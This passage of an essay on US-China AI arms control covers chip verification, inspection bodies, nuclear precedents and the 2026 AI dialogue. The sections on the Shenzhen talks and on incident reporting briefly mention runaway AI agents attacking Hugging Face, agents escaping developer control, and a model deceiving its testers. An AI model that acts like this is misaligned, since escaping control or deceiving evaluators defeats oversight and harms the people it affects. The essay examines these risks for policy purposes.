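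More access can often substitute for missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart argue, but it also exposes secrets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman described. The methods that are ready now put foreign inspectors inside data centres, where a secretive government least wants them, and methods that would reveal less need years of development.

One proposal partly avoids this choice. Training a large model requires moving huge amounts of data between chips, while answering text questions does not. Operators could group their chips into sets of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would check the cables and equipment without reading any code. SALT II similarly used visible features to distinguish Soviet tanker aircraft from bombers. But the limits might block lawful work with images or video, and could stop working if training methods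 change.

Rerunning declared work poses a harder problem because both governments would need a data centre they trusted not to leak a model's design or give false results. Designers of information barriers for warheads have faced the same conflict between secrecy and reliable verification for decades without fully resolving it.

### Alarms without an accuser

An AI agreement would also have to settle who inspects and who decides when. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for a model in 33 arms control treaties from Uppsala University's database in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which draws on work at a research event in April 2026. In two-party treaties, the states inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more members, an international body supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases, and such bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often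 as states did.

They propose a new organisation with a permanent monitoring network. The network would collect data on power grids and chip exports, usage patterns from cloud companies, and readings that operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when a member asked or the data looked odd. Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically. Under the comprehensive test ban, by contrast, a government has to request the inspection and win a council's approval. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that governments have tended not to request such inspections when the suspect had a powerful protector.

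Automatic triggers would produce some false alarms. Suppose the network monitors 1,000 data centres, five of which are breaking the rules. If the alarm goes off at 80% of the violators and 2% of the others, it will flag about four violators and 20 compliant sites. Only one alarm in six would be right, which is enough to justify a visit but not an accusation. Members who kept receiving needless visits might demand a less sensitive alarm. A host could still refuse to let inspectors in, although its refusal would then be public.

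The organisation might struggle to hire inspectors too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If only the United States and China signed, the precedent from past treaties would be for the two sides to inspect each other.

### Hidden sites, old chips and copied models

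Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focused more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models need less compute. A data centre with fewer than about 10,000 chips is hard to distinguish from an ordinary commercial building. A government might even be able to hide a site with 100,000 chips, though this would be difficult.

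How much this matters depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals cap training, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶. Suppose a hidden site has 10,000 chips and each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an H100 in training. The site would reach 10²⁴ operations in three days but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. Satellites could therefore help enforce the highest cap for now, but governments would have to track nearly every chip to enforce the lowest.

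*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes the lowest ceiling and also relies on interviews, informants and whistleblowers to find undeclared sites. It predicts that whistleblowers would come forward because governments would sign such a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI. That is plausible where people can safely report their government, but less so elsewhere.

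Governments can track new chips from the factory, but companies have already sold millions. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to their owners. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but that would still leave about a million chips, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and public research has matched only about 15% of the total to specific data centres. Inspectors in South Africa faced a similar task with uranium, but the government there wanted to help them.

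Trained models are even harder to recover than chips. A model is essentially a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights of dangerous models inside a few heavily guarded data centres and monitoring everything those models do. This could work if the weights have never left those data centres. If someone has already stolen or published them, inspectors can't count the copies. An agreement would therefore be much easier to check if governments made it before the dangerous model existed.

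Even if inspectors could account for every chip, they would still have to tell permitted computation from forbidden computation. Scher and Thiergart think a well-funded government could defeat many of the simple checks based on power use or similar readings. The checks are stronger if inspectors can briefly examine the code and record its normal power use for comparison, but the code is among the things a government most wants to protect. A ceiling on large training runs may also miss the danger, because developers can make an existing model more capable with further training that uses much less compute, or cause harm just by running it.

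## Judging how far the nuclear comparison holds for AI

Even if inspectors could count every chip, an agreement would still require the United States and China to want a limit. In some ways their rivalry over AI resembles the nuclear one. Lonergan quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Yet China warned in a 2021 paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation, which would endanger both countries.

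Secrecy adds to the distrust, as it did in the 1950s. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said before the September 2026 summit that he wanted America and China to move "from opaque to more transparency". In November he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official could use the same argument to justify catching up, which is the security dilemma again. Each side would also fear hidden training runs, and inspections to find them would expose secrets.

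### Where the comparison weakens

Private companies build the most capable AI models, whereas governments owned nuclear weapons from the start. But arms control treaties have allowed inspections at private companies before. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors monitored a privately owned missile plant in Utah from 1988, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants.

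Governments may know less about AI models than the companies that develop them, which is a harder problem. The US government bought the Utah plant's missiles and knew how many it had received, but it may not learn what an AI model can do until the developer reports it. In Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent holds OpenAI's management responsible for a hacking attack by runaway AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools, and says AI companies could slow down at any time.

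Governments could start by regulating their own companies. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) suggests that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before releasing an AI system. Each government could then enforce those duties at home without admitting foreign inspectors.

AI's many civilian uses are a further difficulty. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected power reactors for decades without stopping them from producing electricity. But missile silos had no civilian use, so the SALT I limits on them did not affect civilians. A low cap on AI chips would affect hospitals, banks and software companies, which is a good reason to restrict something narrower, such as the largest training runs or particular military uses.

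Software is also easy to copy, but so were bomb designs, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed American plans that spies had passed to Moscow. Nuclear controls have worked mainly by restricting plutonium and enriched uranium, which nobody can copy, and restricting chips could serve the same purpose for AI. Chip controls would work better for limiting the training of new models than for stopping the use of stolen ones. The Soviet Union had to build a reactor to make plutonium before it could use the American plans, while someone who steals a model can run it on chips already on sale.

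Perry World House argues that people overstate how much the pace of AI change hinders agreement. Some nuclear agreements adapted to new technology. The hotline moved from teleprinters to satellites and fax machines, and New START covered a Russian glider that entered service nine years after the treaty was signed. A rule that a person must authorise every nuclear launch would not need rewriting each time a model improved.

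The argument is less convincing for limits on computing. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years. If the number of chips needed for a given result fell by a factor of three each year, a job that took 100,000 chips when talks of that length opened would take about 6,400 when the leaders signed, and satellites might miss a site that small.

### Disagreement about the danger

After August 1945 no government could doubt what an atomic bomb would do to a city. Informed people still disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a comparable disaster, and this disagreement can determine whether an AI agreement is possible.

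In the prisoner's dilemma from the beginning of this history, each side gets 3 if both limit and 2 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Suppose that if either side builds, both also risk a disaster that would lower each side's payoff by 20. The table shows the payoffs after subtracting the expected loss, for a government that puts the risk at 10% and for one that puts it at 1%.

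| Risk the government expects | Both limit | Only it builds | Both build | Only its rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 1% | 3 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The worried government likes mutual restraint best, as in a stag hunt. The sceptical one does better by building, whether or not its rival builds. If the worried government knows this, it will build too, because a payoff of 0 is better than −1. Evidence that raised the sceptical government's estimate of the risk above 5% would change what it wanted, so sharing safety test results could do more for a deal than promises of good faith.

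A disaster might provide that evidence, but Hiroshima did not lead quickly to an agreement. The Baruch Plan failed within a few years, and the first treaty to restrict the superpowers' nuclear competition came 18 years after the bombing, following the Cuban missile crisis and years of public fear about fallout. Governments have also acted before any disaster. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 banned nuclear weapons from the ocean floor before anyone had put them there, although the ban was easy to accept because neither superpower much wanted to place weapons there.

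### The US-China dialogue of 2026

China's commerce ministry said China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and afterwards each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The American account is in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

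| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the U.S. and China had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text keeps "AI". This could cause confusion, because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. An official might wonder whether a more ordinary failure counted as an "SI incident". Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the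 channel or what each side would tell the other.

The countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement gave few details.

Bessent gave more detail on the AI plans before the next summit, saying that a dialogue in Shenzhen would include sharing testing methods and creating a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

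Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for that month took place. Press accounts of the summit describe the leaders discussing AI but no separate dialogue, and no results from one have become public.

Bessent said the leaders reached an understanding on military AI. In a single interview on 20 November, he described it in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the third might require only that an officer approve the start of a campaign. *Trump and Xi agreed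 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

### Is this arms control?

Lonergan argues that the September plans are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not restrain AI development or change the balance of AI power, and they include no verification or enforcement. That seems right for the dialogue and the incident channel. They are even less specific than the 1963 hotline memorandum, which set out the equipment, the cable route and a duty to deliver messages promptly.

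Many arms control agreements, including the Moscow Treaty, had no verification measures of their own, so the lack of verification doesn't by itself settle whether the September plans count as arms control. Lonergan's stronger point is that the plans limit nothing. But under Schelling and Halperin's broader definition, even a channel that made accidental war less likely would count.

Lonergan was writing two weeks before the Shenzhen summit. If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding reached there limits how both countries may use AI, so it is a very weak form of arms control. Without an agreed text, though, neither government could easily show that the other had broken it.

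### Channels first

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before such a crisis happens. Nuclear history supports starting this way. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline before they could agree to limit any weapons, and several such arrangements outlived the later treaties.

But a channel helps only if officials know when to use it and the message reaches the right people. In 1995 Norway's notice of a rocket launch never reached Russian radar operators. The 1971 accidents agreement listed some events that each side had to report. An AI version might list an agent that escapes its developer's control, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, or an AI-run attack on a power grid that neither government ordered. Even then, a government might stay silent, because reporting a failure could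 reveal what its models can do.

The first AI dialogue took place within the trade talks, which gives officials a regular place to meet but could also let tariff disputes disrupt discussions of AI safety. The American and Soviet navies kept their annual meetings on incidents at sea separate from other disputes, so they could meet even in the months after the invasion of Afghanistan.

### Trading for a slowdown

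The law professor Peter Salib proposes using trade pressure to bargain for a mutual slowdown in AI. This is more ambitious than a hotline because it would restrain the competition itself. Trade sanctions could also punish cheating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a side keeps its promise if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If sanctions reduced a cheater's payoff by another point each year after it was caught, that threshold would fall from one half to one third. If detection took two years, the sanctions would lower the threshold from about 0.71 to 0.58.

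That calculation assumes that sanctions don't hurt the side imposing them, but the recent trade war suggests they can. China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

Chips may also give Washington less leverage than it expects. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, as China tries to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres. Washington can bargain with restrictions only if it is willing to lift them, and Bessent presented these as a way to protect America's lead.

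Pressure on Moscow had mixed results during the Cold War. Washington refused to conclude START until Moscow dealt with the Krasnoyarsk radar, and Gorbachev gave up the radar because he wanted the treaty. In 1974, Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. Moscow cancelled the trade agreement in January 1975 rather than accept this. Pressure probably works better when the other leader wants the larger deal and can comply without appearing to submit. An AI slowdown would also require the United States to limit its own companies, which trade pressure on China cannot achieve.

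### Treating AI risk like disease

Another strategy is to treat dangerous AI incidents like disease outbreaks, which every country benefits from hearing about early. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an event meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, is unusual, could spread across borders, or might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A similar test would give an AI channel the reporting threshold it lacks.

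Nuclear accident reporting offers a precedent for reporting AI failures. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, workers at a Swedish power plant detected radiation before the Soviet Union announced it. Five months later, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It required countries to report reactor accidents that could affect other countries, but let them choose whether to report weapons accidents. Governments may likewise report failures of commercial AI more readily than failures of military AI.

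Outsiders could detect the Chernobyl accident because its fallout crossed borders. An AI agent that attacks other companies also leaves victims who can report the attack, but a model that deceives its testers inside a laboratory may leave no trace outside it. Health reporting has failed too, as when the WHO first learned of the outbreak that became the COVID-19 pandemic from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website, not from a formal notification by China.

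This approach could include other countries and help with criminals and other non-state actors, a danger Bessent says both governments share. But it would probably need an international body, and the two leaders disagree about global rules. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). For now, a reporting system between the two countries looks more feasible than a global one.

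### Letting researchers lead

A position paper from June 2026 argues that AI researchers should lead the research on verification. Scientists usefully led such work during the Cold War, when private American seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet test site two years before the two governments jointly measured each other's explosions.

Technical success does not guarantee a treaty. The Trilateral Initiative ended even though its working group had found no technical obstacle to IAEA checks. Many of the AI researchers who know the largest models best also work for the companies that inspectors would check, a conflict of interest that the seismologists mostly avoided. Researchers outside those companies would need access to realistic equipment, and each government would have to decide which results its scientists could share with the other government's scientists.

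Even so, work on verification should probably begin now, alongside an incident channel with a written list of triggers. Neither requires a country to slow its AI development, and some verification methods will take years to build. A later agreement to slow down could use both, but without verification, each side would have to make a visible concession in return for a promise it couldn't check.
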